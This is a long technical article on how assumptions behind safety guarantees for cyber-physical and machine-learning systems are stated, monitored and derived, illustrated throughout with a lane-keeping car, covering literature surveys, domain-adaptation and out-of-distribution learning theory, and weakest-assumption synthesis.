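Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 to find out what researchers state when they publish a guarantee. Of these papers, 43 were about verification (proving properties of a system), 36 about designing controllers, and 25 about runtime assurance, in which a program checks the system during operation and steps in if necessary. The team extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

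For each guarantee, they looked for the conditions it depended on, signalled by "assume" or by phrases such as "under", "given" and "provided that". They copied each assumption word for word, restated it as a claim that could be false, and tried to write it in symbols. They also recorded what the original paper said would happen if the assumption failed.

They then sorted the assumptions with 14 tags, such as sensing, timing and human behaviour, which they developed as they read. An assumption can have several tags. For example, a limit on the delay of a perception system counts as both timing and perception. The 423 assumptions have 637 tags in total, and the percentages for kinds of assumption are shares of those tags. The team double-coded a sample of 10–20% and settled disagreements case by case, but did not report how often the coders agreed.

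### Mostly models

Modelling assumptions make up 53.8% of the tags. Most of these concern the mathematical form chosen for the system, such as a particular set of equations for how a car moves. Another 14.3% of all tags concern whether the model matches the real machine. Sensing and perception together account for only 8.5%, or about 54 tags in 104 papers.

The external constraints category contains 19.0% of the tags, but more than half of these concern tools such as simulators and risk maps. The environment and other agents in it account for 7.1%. That leaves about a dozen tags for human behaviour, faults and tampering combined, partly because Li and colleagues excluded research on human interaction and security.

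Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility guarantees (that a valid plan exists) or performance guarantees (such as accuracy or low cost), even though perception errors can easily make a vehicle unsafe. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall scarcity of perception assumptions, because it divides fewer than 40 perception tags among nine kinds of guarantee.

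Researchers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even though many of the systems contained one. They usually treated the network as some smooth function. The assumptions they did state were typically about training or about how fast the output can change with the input. A limit on that rate of change is useful in a proof, but it does not make the output correct. For example, a lane-keeping network that reported "centred" for every image would satisfy any such limit.

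Li and colleagues were also concerned about starting conditions. Many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts within a stated set of conditions. A proof that assumes the lane-keeping car starts within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre does not cover a driver who switches the system on at 0.5 metres.

### Chance and time

An assumption about the offset error can take several forms. "The error is at most 0.3 metres" needs only arithmetic. "The error exceeds 0.3 metres in at most one image in 100,000" needs probability. "The error never exceeds 0.3 metres for more than two images in a row" needs a notation for time, such as the temporal logics engineers use, which have symbols for "always", "eventually" and "within two seconds".

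Li and colleagues recorded which of 21 language features each assumption needed, and counted 2,299 uses. Probability, distributions and statistics account for 14.1% of the uses, and temporal logics for 3.0%. The most common features are more basic, such as variables, named components and arithmetic.

The 14.1% amounts to about 324 uses of these features among 423 assumptions, and is not the share of assumptions that mention chance. If an assumption about chance typically uses two of these features, more than a third of the assumptions involve chance. Li and colleagues complain more specifically that researchers often replace a probability with a fixed worst case. A reader then can't tell whether anything beyond the worst case is impossible or merely unlikely.

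### At most two missing in any four

In *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements*, Yang and Ozay (2021) design controllers for systems that sometimes lose a measurement, for example because something blocks a camera's view. They assume that the first measurement arrives and that at most $k$ measurements are missing in any $m$ consecutive steps. Li and colleagues praise this sensing assumption for being fully explicit.

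In the following example, 1 is a measurement that arrives and 0 is one that is lost. With $m = 4$ and $k = 2$, the sequence 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 is allowed because any four consecutive steps contain exactly two losses. The sequence 1 0 1 0 0 is not allowed because its last four steps contain three losses.

Yang and Ozay also describe a looser version that counts losses in separate blocks of four, rather than in any four consecutive images. This version allows 1 1 0 0 followed by 0 0 1 1, which has four losses in a row. If the lane-keeping car takes 20 images a second and travels at 30 metres per second, it travels at most 4.5 metres from one usable image to the next under the strict version, but can travel 7.5 metres under the looser one. If the assumption were only that half of all images are usable on average, this distance would have no limit. The car could go a whole minute without a usable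 image if every image in the minute before had been usable.

Whenever a measurement arrives, the controller prepares enough commands to last through the longest gap the assumption still allows. After three good measurements in a row, two losses could follow, so it prepares three commands. If two of the last three measurements were lost, the next one must arrive, so one command is enough.

Yang and Ozay tried this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. With some of the pedestrian's positions missing, the controller still guaranteed safety but tended to slow down where a controller with full information would accelerate. A controller that planned without any later measurements was also safe but could never let the car cross.

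An engineer can check this assumption by counting zeros in a log. The equations also make a much stronger assumption, that every measurement that arrives is exactly right, and the controller has to know which measurements are missing. The lane-keeping network meets neither condition, because it outputs an offset for every image, even one with no visible paint. Half a second of glare would spoil ten images in a row and break the bound of two in four, but the log would contain ten ordinary-looking numbers. The maker would have to add a component that marks images as unusable, and state how often that component may be wrong.

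### Four recommendations

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish guarantees do four things:

- State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the shape and size of the set of starting conditions, and show how the result changes with its size.
- State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, lost measurements and delay, or the minimum rate at which the system must detect objects that matter for safety. Show how the guarantee changes as these conditions are tightened or relaxed.
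- Report a few numbers about the neural network, such as its calibration error or a limit on how fast its output changes. Designers of benchmarks should include variants in which only the network differs.
- Name every source of randomness and set an acceptable risk for each.

For the last of these, they suggest a standard form with two levels of chance. Let $q$ be the probability that the guarantee holds in operation for a system built from one particular set of data. Collecting the data is also partly random, so $q$ varies from one data set to another. The researchers would then state that

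$$P(q \geq 1 - \alpha) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk in operation and $\delta$ the accepted risk of unlucky data. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.05 for the lane-keeping car. If the maker could collect its data and build the system 100 times over, about 95 or more of the resulting systems would keep their lane on at least 999 drives in 1,000. The form keeps bad luck in the data apart from bad luck on the road. However, it has no term for the possibility that the car meets other conditions than those behind $q$. If $q$ describes summer drives, both figures may be correct and still tell a buyer in northern Norway very little about January.

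The advice to vary the sensing conditions is probably the most useful for auditing. Suppose a proof assumes an offset error of at most 0.3 metres, and an engineer finds an error of 0.35 metres in the logs. The engineer needs to know whether the car might drift a few centimetres farther or whether the proof no longer gives any limit. Without the sensitivity analysis, somebody has to redo the proof to find out.

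### What people monitor

Writers on monitoring pay close attention to a system's inputs but are less clear about which claim depends on them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 sources on how to monitor learned systems after release, of which 100 are formal publications and 36 are grey literature, such as blogs, white papers, preprints and the documentation of commercial tools.

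Model performance, such as accuracy, was among the most commonly monitored aspects in both the formal and the grey literature. Data drift, a change in the distribution of inputs, made up 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the grey literature. The motives for monitoring differed more, with safety violations a motive about twice as often in the formal literature (17% against 8%) and declining performance about twice as often in the grey literature (28% against 13%). This is only a rough comparison of researchers with practitioners, because about a third of the grey items were research preprints.

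Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners typically decide what to monitor from past incidents, intuition, or trial and error, and that most published approaches pay little attention to the setting in which a system works. These findings suggest that few sources name the assumption that a monitor checks, although Naveed and colleagues did not count how many do.

A drift monitor checks one general assumption, that inputs still resemble the training data. Suppose the share of night images from the lane-keeping car rises from 10% to 30% and the monitor raises an alarm. The engineers can't tell whether the 0.3-metre bound still holds unless somebody has recorded how it depends on light.

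Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. Teams in six of the sessions tracked statistics about their model's predictions, but teams in only two had written explicit rules about the world, such as the possible range of a customer's age. One team had a simple environmental assumption it could check. It knew that about 5% of cases should be positive, so it would treat a sudden jump to 20% as a sign that either the population had changed or the model was broken.

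In five sessions, people knew at least some of the criteria for a correct output but had not written them down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, so the results may not apply to car makers, who must follow more safety standards.

### What literature surveys cannot show

The choice of papers affects all these figures. Li and colleagues searched with a fixed set of keywords and left out papers that had no obvious guarantee or resembled ones they already had. They acknowledge that this probably gave them too many papers on modelling and verification and too few on perception and deployed systems. The selection may therefore have inflated the 53.8% for modelling. They have opened a public form, *Collecting Papers on Assumptions and Guarantees in Cyber-Physical Systems*,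 where anyone can suggest more papers. This may fill gaps, but people who care about stating assumptions are the most likely to respond.

Naveed and colleagues excluded papers that only present a method for detecting drift or unusual inputs, and company pages whose terms restrict use in research. Their grey literature came partly from the first 200 Google results. Their percentages therefore describe a selection of sources about monitoring and do not measure what share of deployed systems have a particular monitor.

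The coding also required judgement. A statement such as "the controller knows the car's position to within 0.1 metres" could count as sensing or as part of the mathematical model. Li and colleagues warn that their tag for the model's form, which they used about 226 times, may include assumptions that belonged under other tags. If one in five of those uses concerned sensing or perception, the combined share of those two categories would rise from 8.5% to nearly 16%. Modelling would still be far ahead, so the main result is fairly safe, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

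Li and colleagues needed a passage to quote for every assumption, so they could not count assumptions that left no trace in the text. A paper may omit a perception assumption because the researchers never considered it, thought it too obvious to mention, or ran out of space.

Companies publish even less about their assumptions. A car maker may have a long list of them in a confidential safety case, where a literature survey would not find it, or it may have no list at all. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report that engineers often set monitoring rules by individual judgement and record them only in chat messages or personal notes. An authority that can demand the safety case could find out whether a particular maker has such a list.

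Records of failures can also reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. In *UACFinder*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied design models for medical devices and observed that developers find most of the assumptions they take for granted too tedious to document. They report that recalls caused by software failures had reached a record high in the US Food and Drug Administration's recall database, and they name violations of unspecified assumptions as a major cause.

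## Theorems on what unlabelled data can reveal

After release, the lane-keeping car takes millions of images, but nobody records the correct offset for most of them. Images that come with the correct answer are called *labelled*, and the rest *unlabelled*. Labels are expensive because somebody has to measure the road or match the image to a precise map, whereas unlabelled images cost almost nothing. Drift monitors therefore work without labels, and learning theorists have worked out fairly exactly what they can establish by comparing inputs alone. Most of the theorists' results concern classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a few classes (here two), and some of the results apply to every possible monitor.

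### A bound with a hidden term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, distinguish the *source* conditions, which produced the labelled training data, from the *target* conditions, in which the classifier will work. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce, and $h$ one of them. $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the probabilities that $h$ is wrong in the source and target conditions. The bound is

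$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Engineers can measure the source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, on labelled images that they kept out of training.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the inputs under the two sets of conditions. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of the inputs under each set, and half the divergence is the largest change in that fraction for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of training images and 6% of new ones, half the divergence is at least 0.05. Disagreements can be counted from the classifiers' outputs alone, without labels.

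The last term is the least combined error of any single classifier:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')].$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ does well in both sets of conditions, and we cannot expect training on source data to produce a classifier that works in the target conditions. Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the target conditions, because it depends on error rates there.

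To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error in the source and target conditions. In the target conditions, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often there than in the source conditions, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the source and target errors of $h^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

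An engineer has to estimate the divergence from samples, which adds a margin to the bound because the samples may be unrepresentative. The margin depends on the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of 10, a million unlabelled images from each set of conditions and a 5% accepted chance of failure, the margin in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' formula is about 0.07. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, the margin is more than 20, and the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The formula is therefore of little use for certifying a real network, and is more useful as a list of what a claim about new conditions depends on.

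### Identical images of a wet road

Suppose the car also has a classifier that decides from a camera image whether standing water is "crossable" or "too deep". The surface reflects the sky, so images of shallow and deep water look identical. The water was too deep in 2% of training cases, but in a storm this rises to 40%.

Any classifier must give identical images the same output, so $H$ in effect contains two classifiers. One always outputs "crossable", with an error of 0.02 in training and 0.40 in the storm. The other always outputs "too deep", with errors of 0.98 and 0.60. The smaller total is 0.42, so $\lambda = 0.42$. The two classifiers disagree on every image in both conditions, so the divergence is zero. For the classifier that always outputs "crossable", the bound is

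$$0.02 + 0 + 0.42 = 0.44,$$

and its true error is 0.40. The bound is correct, but only somebody who already knows about the 40% can calculate it. An engineer with unlabelled images has a source error of 0.02 and a divergence of zero, and would see no reason for alarm.

This is a concept shift, because the same image now has a different probability of showing deep water. The storm images have the same distribution as the training images, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two except by chance, however many images the engineer collects. To detect the shift, the engineer has to measure something other than the images.

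With a depth sensor's reading as an input, $H$ can also contain the rule "too deep if the depth exceeds the limit". If the limit is correct, this rule is never wrong and $\lambda$ falls to zero. The rule disagrees with "always crossable" on 2% of training cases and 40% of storm cases, so half the divergence rises to 0.38. The bound for "always crossable" becomes $0.02 + 0.38 + 0 = 0.40$, which equals its true error. The danger now shows up in the divergence, which unlabelled data can reveal, instead of in $\lambda$, which nobody could see.

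A rain gauge is cheaper and less direct. Suppose heavy rain preceded 5% of the training cases, the water was too deep in 40% of those, and it was never too deep otherwise, which gives the 2% overall. In the storm, heavy rain precedes every case, and a drift monitor would easily detect the rise from 5% to 100%. The engineer could then predict the 40% error from the labelled training cases with heavy rain. For a given image and rainfall, the probability of deep water has not changed, so the extra measurement has turned a concept shift into a covariate shift. The prediction still assumes that the drains work as well as they did in training. If leaves have blocked them, 40% is too low, and the gauge will not detect the blockage.

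Even a few labels would be enough to detect the difference. If somebody measured the depth at ten randomly chosen crossings, the chance of finding at least two that were too deep would be about 95% during the storm and about 2% under the training conditions.

### Why a better algorithm cannot remove the problem

The bound holds however the engineers chose the classifier, but it is only an upper limit, so an algorithm that used the new inputs might succeed without a small $\lambda$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do so in general. The paper examines three assumptions: a small divergence, a small $\lambda$, and covariate shift without concept shift. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. In that situation, for any algorithm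 and any amount of data, there is a case in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the target inputs.

Their construction adapts easily to the wet road. Suppose software reduces each image to a whole number from 0 to 999, and each classifier in $H$ gives one answer below some threshold and the other above it. The training images all show crossable water and are spread evenly over the odd numbers. The new images are spread evenly over the even numbers. Two threshold classifiers disagree only on the numbers between their thresholds, and in any such range the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one. Half the divergence is therefore at most 1/500.

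Suppose that in one possible world all the even-numbered images show crossable water, and in another they all show deep water. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because no number occurs in both data sets and so no answer has changed. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. Whatever classifier it outputs, the error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so the error is at least one half in one of them.

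The example of odd and even images is artificial, but it shows a weakness in the covariate-shift assumption. Two photographs of a road are almost never identical in every pixel, so the data will hardly ever contain the same image with two different answers. Covariate shift alone therefore comes close to failing Li and colleagues' requirement that an assumption be falsifiable. Engineers need to add an assumption such as "images that look alike have the same answer", and it is this added assumption that fails on the wet road.

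Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. The rain-gauge calculation was a simple case. Suppose the image numbers run from 0 to 100, and the water is crossable below 70, too deep from 70 to 90, and crossable again above 90. The best single threshold on evenly spread training data labels everything above 70 "too deep" and is wrong on 10% of cases. In use, all the images lie above 90. If the water there is still crossable, the ordinary classifier is always wrong and one trained with reweighting is always right. If the water there is now too deep, the results are reversed. The training data and the unlabelled new images are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot tell from them whether to reweight.

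Stronger assumptions help only partly. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, including that a small known set of classifiers contains a perfect one, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, which therefore have provable value.

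### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Designers of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector have even less data, because they train it before any of the unfamiliar inputs arrive. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when such a detector can be learned. They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the best achievable error in all of them. If the set contains every conceivable situation, detection is learnable only with a trivial set of classifiers.

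One obstacle is overlap, where the same image can come from familiar or unfamiliar conditions. A detector can avoid all mistakes on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by rejecting everything, but no detector can do both when the two overlap. The best detector depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which cannot be learned from the training data.

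Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected neural networks, a standard design, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera satisfies this condition, but a one-megapixel camera with 256 grey levels can produce $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different images, so the condition offers no practical help. Detection becomes learnable under more favourable conditions, for example when unfamiliar inputs are separated from familiar ones by a minimum distance and the classifiers are suitable. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches similar conclusions for a measure based only on whether familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones. Both papers advise designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting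 a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap is insufficient, even for an algorithm that can collect any amount of data before stopping, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But they give working algorithms for several cases, including when there is a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and when probability densities vary smoothly. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, a single sample size is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions. Otherwise the algorithm will eventually stop, but nobody can say beforehand how many images it will need, which makes a test programme hard to plan.

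All these conditions partly concern inputs that nobody has collected yet, so training data cannot confirm them. An image whited out by glare may well be some distance from every training image, but the storm images of deep water are at a distance of zero. Benchmarks show how well actual detectors perform, but a good score is evidence only about the unfamiliar inputs in the benchmark.

### Rejecting the new data as a whole

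The prospects improve if an algorithm can study a batch of unlabelled new inputs and is allowed to refuse. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan define a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled new data. It either rejects the new data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. The definition has two requirements, each of which may fail with a small probability $\delta$:

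- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the new conditions.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of the measurements and of products of several measurements:

1. Compute all the moments of the new data for products of up to $k$ measurements.
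2. Reject if any of them is too far from the corresponding moment of the training distribution.
3. Otherwise fit a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled training data, and use its sign as the classifier.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the moments match, and the fitted polynomial is close to a good approximation of the true rule on the training inputs, it will also be close to that approximation on the new inputs.

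The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs. It does assume that the correct answers follow the same rule in both sets of conditions, and that this rule belongs to a known, fairly simple class, such as weighted sums compared with a threshold. The efficient algorithms also need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. If no rule in the class fits both sets of data perfectly, the error guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of $\lambda$ plus $\varepsilon$, and Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable.

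The learner also needs a lot of computation. With 100 measurements and $k = 4$, it has to compare about 4.6 million moments, and a camera image has far more than 100 pixels. For some classes, such as convex regions, any learner that meets both requirements needs time exponential in the number of measurements, although ordinary learning is much faster.

Completeness only requires a learner to accept unchanged data, so the learner may reject a harmless shift, such as a larger share of bends. But it must accept the harmful change on the wet road, because the storm images have the same distribution as the training images. With $\lambda$ at 0.42, its guarantee there is almost useless.

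### Declining individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets a classifier abstain on individual inputs, so that one foggy morning need not mean rejecting a month of images. Its learner, Rejectron, receives labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from a new distribution $Q$. It first fits an ordinary classifier $h$, then searches for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains on every input where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a set share of the new inputs.

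Suppose a classifier predicts from visibility alone whether the lane-keeping network is reliable. In the training data, the network was reliable at 120 metres and above and unreliable at 80 metres and below, with no examples in between. Thresholds of 81 and 119 metres fit these data equally well. If many new images have a visibility of about 100 metres, Rejectron will find that the two thresholds classify them differently and will decline to classify them.

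The argument that the method is correct assumes that the true rule is in the class, and so is a possible rival to $h$, and that it stays the same. If $h$ were wrong on too many of the remaining new inputs, the true rule would agree with $h$ in training and disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would not have ended. On the wet road, no rule based on the image separates deep from shallow water, and the method would decline none of the storm images.

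The new inputs must be available as a batch, because some errors can be detected only by examining many inputs together. A hundred nearly identical images on which $h$ is wrong may each look normal, and only their number is suspicious. The method therefore suits a nightly review of the car's logs better than a decision within 50 milliseconds, although the resulting rule can also screen later images from the same new conditions.

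For a class with VC dimension $v$, and $n$ examples from each distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that the classifier answers wrongly on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of the new inputs and declines at most $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from the training distribution, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $v = 10$, $n$ equal to a million and $\delta$ at 0.05, the limits are 6.8% for wrong answers and 3.4% for declined inputs. Lowering the limit on wrong answers to one in 100,000, the rate in the lane-keeping car's safety case, would take about 100 trillion examples of each kind. A better algorithm could not reduce that number much, because for some classes the error and rejection rates must add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{v/n}$.

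The limit on declined inputs applies only to the training distribution. In conditions unlike any in training, the classifier may decline every input and still satisfy the guarantee. This avoids wrong predictions, but it could also mean that a lane-keeping system never switches on in a snowstorm.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The lane-keeping network outputs a number, so results on binary classifiers do not apply to it directly. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient testable-learning algorithms for broad classes of numerical predictors, including some neural networks. The error guarantee still depends on $\lambda$.

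*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting a whole data set and declining individual inputs are computationally equivalent when the training distribution can be anything. To convert a learner that does the first into one that does the second, the proof splits the inputs into regions. In some regions the whole-set learner accepts and supplies a classifier, while regions that contain almost only new inputs are declined. Efficient testable learning is therefore probably impossible even for weighted sums with a threshold, unless engineers assume something about the training distribution or obtain extra information. If the learner can obtain that information by requesting labels for inputs of its own choosing before the new data arrive, an efficient method exists for this class with no assumptions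 on either distribution.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an explicit exchange rate between errors and refusals. With a setting $R$, the classifier declines roughly $1/R$ of the training inputs at most, and its rate of wrong answers on new inputs is at most

$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + R\,(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{training error}) + \varepsilon,$$

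where the two $\lambda$ terms are the test and training parts of the combined error. If both parts and the training error are 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, $R = 20$ gives at most 4.1% wrong answers with about 5% declined. Reducing the declined share to 1% raises the limit on wrong answers to about 20%.

These results assume that a system's actions don't affect its later inputs. But in a closed loop, one bad steering command changes all the later images. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to this case. Its algorithm receives recordings of an expert's actions in the training environment. It also receives recordings from the new environment that show where the same expert went but not the actions, such as dashcam footage without steering data. The algorithm picks a driving policy that matches the training recordings and a small set of rival policies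 that match them equally well. The car follows the chosen policy until a rival would act differently, and then stops.

With a million candidate policies, ten million recorded drives in each environment and an accepted 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the limit on how often the policy stops in the training environment is about 4.6%. In the new environment, its cost can exceed the expert's by at most the same percentage of the maximum cost of a drive. The expert's policy must be among the candidates, although a more general version of the theorem only requires it to be close to one of them. The guarantee weakens if the expert behaves differently in the new environment, and it covers only costs incurred before the policy stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over safely in a blizzard, but stopping on a motorway in a blizzard can be dangerous, so the safety of stopping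 needs a separate argument.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the usual error benchmark with one defined without the unobserved labels, so an algorithm can minimise it directly. It also gives sharper guarantees. But this benchmark cannot reveal the deep water either, because any quantity computed from training labels and unlabelled inputs has the same value for the storm as for ordinary weather.

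### Matching assumptions to evidence

With inputs alone, the maker of the lane-keeping car can check statements about the inputs, such as that night images still make up about 10% of the total, that brightness stays within the range of the training data, and that few images fall where equally good classifiers disagree. A failed check shows where the evidence about the network no longer applies, though the network may still be right there. Passing a check supports a claim about errors only if the relation between images and correct answers has stayed the same.

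Checking that the offset error stays below 0.3 metres requires labels, for instance from a precise map. Measuring tyre grip or water depth, or detecting paint that the network misses, requires another sensor that responds to the property being checked. A second camera behind the same windscreen would not be enough, because it would record the same reflection of the sky. Labels cover only the roads and weeks in which they were collected, so ten measured crossings in one storm are weak evidence about the next storm.

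The remaining assumptions concern cases nobody has measured: that the same image will mean the same thing next winter, that dangerous images will look different from familiar ones, or that one classifier could do well in both old and new conditions. Engineers have to argue for these from knowledge of the world. For example, a given rainfall might be expected to produce the same depth of water as before because the road authority clears the drains every autumn. This argument replaces a quantity that no camera can measure with a claim about drains that an inspector can check, though it does not prove that $\lambda$ is small.

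## Deriving assumptions from a safety requirement

Most of the assumptions so far depended on someone thinking of them, such as the weather conditions listed in a standard, the low sun identified in a hazard analysis, and the drains an engineer remembered. Engineers can also derive an assumption from the safety requirement by calculating how accurate the network must be for the requirement to hold.

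### A calculation for the lane-keeping car

Suppose the lane is 3.8 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the car may stray up to 1 metre from the centre. Let $y$ be its true offset in metres, positive to the right, and $e$ the network's error, so that the controller receives the estimate $y + e$. In each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, while wind and bumps push it sideways by a disturbance $w$ of at most 0.1 metres. The next offset is then

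$$y_{\text{next}} = y - 0.5(y + e) + w = 0.5(y - e) + w.$$

This model leaves out the car's heading and the delay between image and steering, so it tolerates larger errors than the 0.3 metres in the earlier examples.

The requirement is that $|y|$ never exceeds 1. A push in the worst direction uses up 0.1 of that metre, so the other term can be at most 0.9:

$$0.5\,|y - e| \le 0.9, \quad \text{or} \quad |y - e| \le 1.8.$$

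This is the *weakest assumption* for one step, meaning the least demanding condition under which the requirement holds. Whenever it fails, some push the model allows will take the car past the limit. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre and the condition holds at every step, the car stays within 1 metre for the whole drive.

An engineer may prefer a limit on $e$ alone, because it is easier to state and test. In the worst case, the car is 1 metre out and the error has the opposite sign to the offset, so $|y - e|$ equals $1 + |e|$. The limit $|e| \le 0.8$ therefore works for every position. The table compares the two conditions.

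| True offset | Errors allowed by the weakest condition | Errors allowed by the uniform limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.8 to 1.8 m | −0.8 to 0.8 m |
| 0.5 m to the right | −1.3 to 2.3 m | −0.8 to 0.8 m |
| 1 m to the right | −0.8 to 2.8 m | −0.8 to 0.8 m |

In the last row, with an error of −0.8 metres, the network outputs an offset of 0.2 metres. The controller then moves the car only 0.1 metres to the left, and a gust can push it back to the limit. With an error of +2.8 metres, the network outputs 3.8 metres, and the controller moves the car 1.9 metres to the left, which leaves it 0.9 metres from the centre on the other side. An overestimate is much less dangerous than an underestimate here because the car starts with two metres of room on its left and none on its right. Such a large move would be uncomfortable for passengers, but comfort is a separate requirement with its own condition.

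The same arithmetic shows how far the car can drift if the network's errors slightly exceed the assumed limit. If errors stay within a limit $E$, a car that starts near the centre stays within $E + 0.2$ metres of it. If the logs contain errors of up to 0.9 metres, the car could therefore drift 1.1 metres from the centre, which is 10 centimetres over the line. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommended this kind of sensitivity analysis in their survey of guarantees.

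Calculating one step ahead is enough here because the controller can keep the car within the limit from any position inside it, provided the estimate is accurate. In a model that included heading, a car could be 0.95 metres out and pointing at the verge, inside the limit but certain to cross it. The engineer would first have to remove such states from the permitted set, and the condition on $e$ would become stricter.

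### Assumptions that a system can check

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making this backward reasoning a general method. A proof normally needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a requirement. They point out that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables the environment model should contain. A model that lets the environment do almost anything avoids this problem but produces so many spurious failures that the proof attempt becomes useless.

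Seshia and colleagues propose *introspective environment modelling* as an alternative. Engineers analyse the system to find assumptions about its environment that are sufficient for it to meet the requirement and that it can monitor efficiently as it runs. If there is a human operator, the assumptions should also translate into an explanation of why the system may be unable to meet the requirement. Ideally, engineers would find the weakest sufficient assumptions, but Seshia and colleagues accept that they may need stronger ones that can be checked and understood.

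In the lane-keeping example, the car cannot check the condition $|y - e| \le 1.8$ because it can measure neither $y$ nor $e$; if it could measure $y$, it would not need the network. The uniform limit $|e| \le 0.8$ is stronger but no easier to check. The car can check whether the paint in the image is at least 20 brightness levels brighter than the road, but this check is sufficient only if tests have linked that contrast to the size of the error. Seshia and colleagues say that extracting monitorable assumptions is feasible in simple cases. A later paper, *Introspective Environment Modeling*, formalises the problem and describes an approach to a simplified version.

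*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) starts with a specification that no system could meet and, before any system has been designed, looks for assumptions that would make it achievable. The paper shows that in some situations no unique weakest assumption exists, and that in others computing one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Suppose a car must choose a side of an obstacle before it can see past it. "The left side is clear" is sufficient for a car that goes left, and "the right side is clear" is sufficient for one that goes right. "At least one side is clear" is weaker than both but insufficient, because the car has to commit before it knows which side is clear. This problem did not arise in the lane-keeping calculation because the controller was already fixed.

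For larger models, a program can search for the conditions. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) starts from a requirement on a model's outputs and finds conditions on its input signals over time, using a decision tree designed to yield a readable formula. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, search for formulas that combine several variables arithmetically. A search limited to one variable at a time could find $|e| \le 0.8$ but not $|y - e| \le 1.8$.

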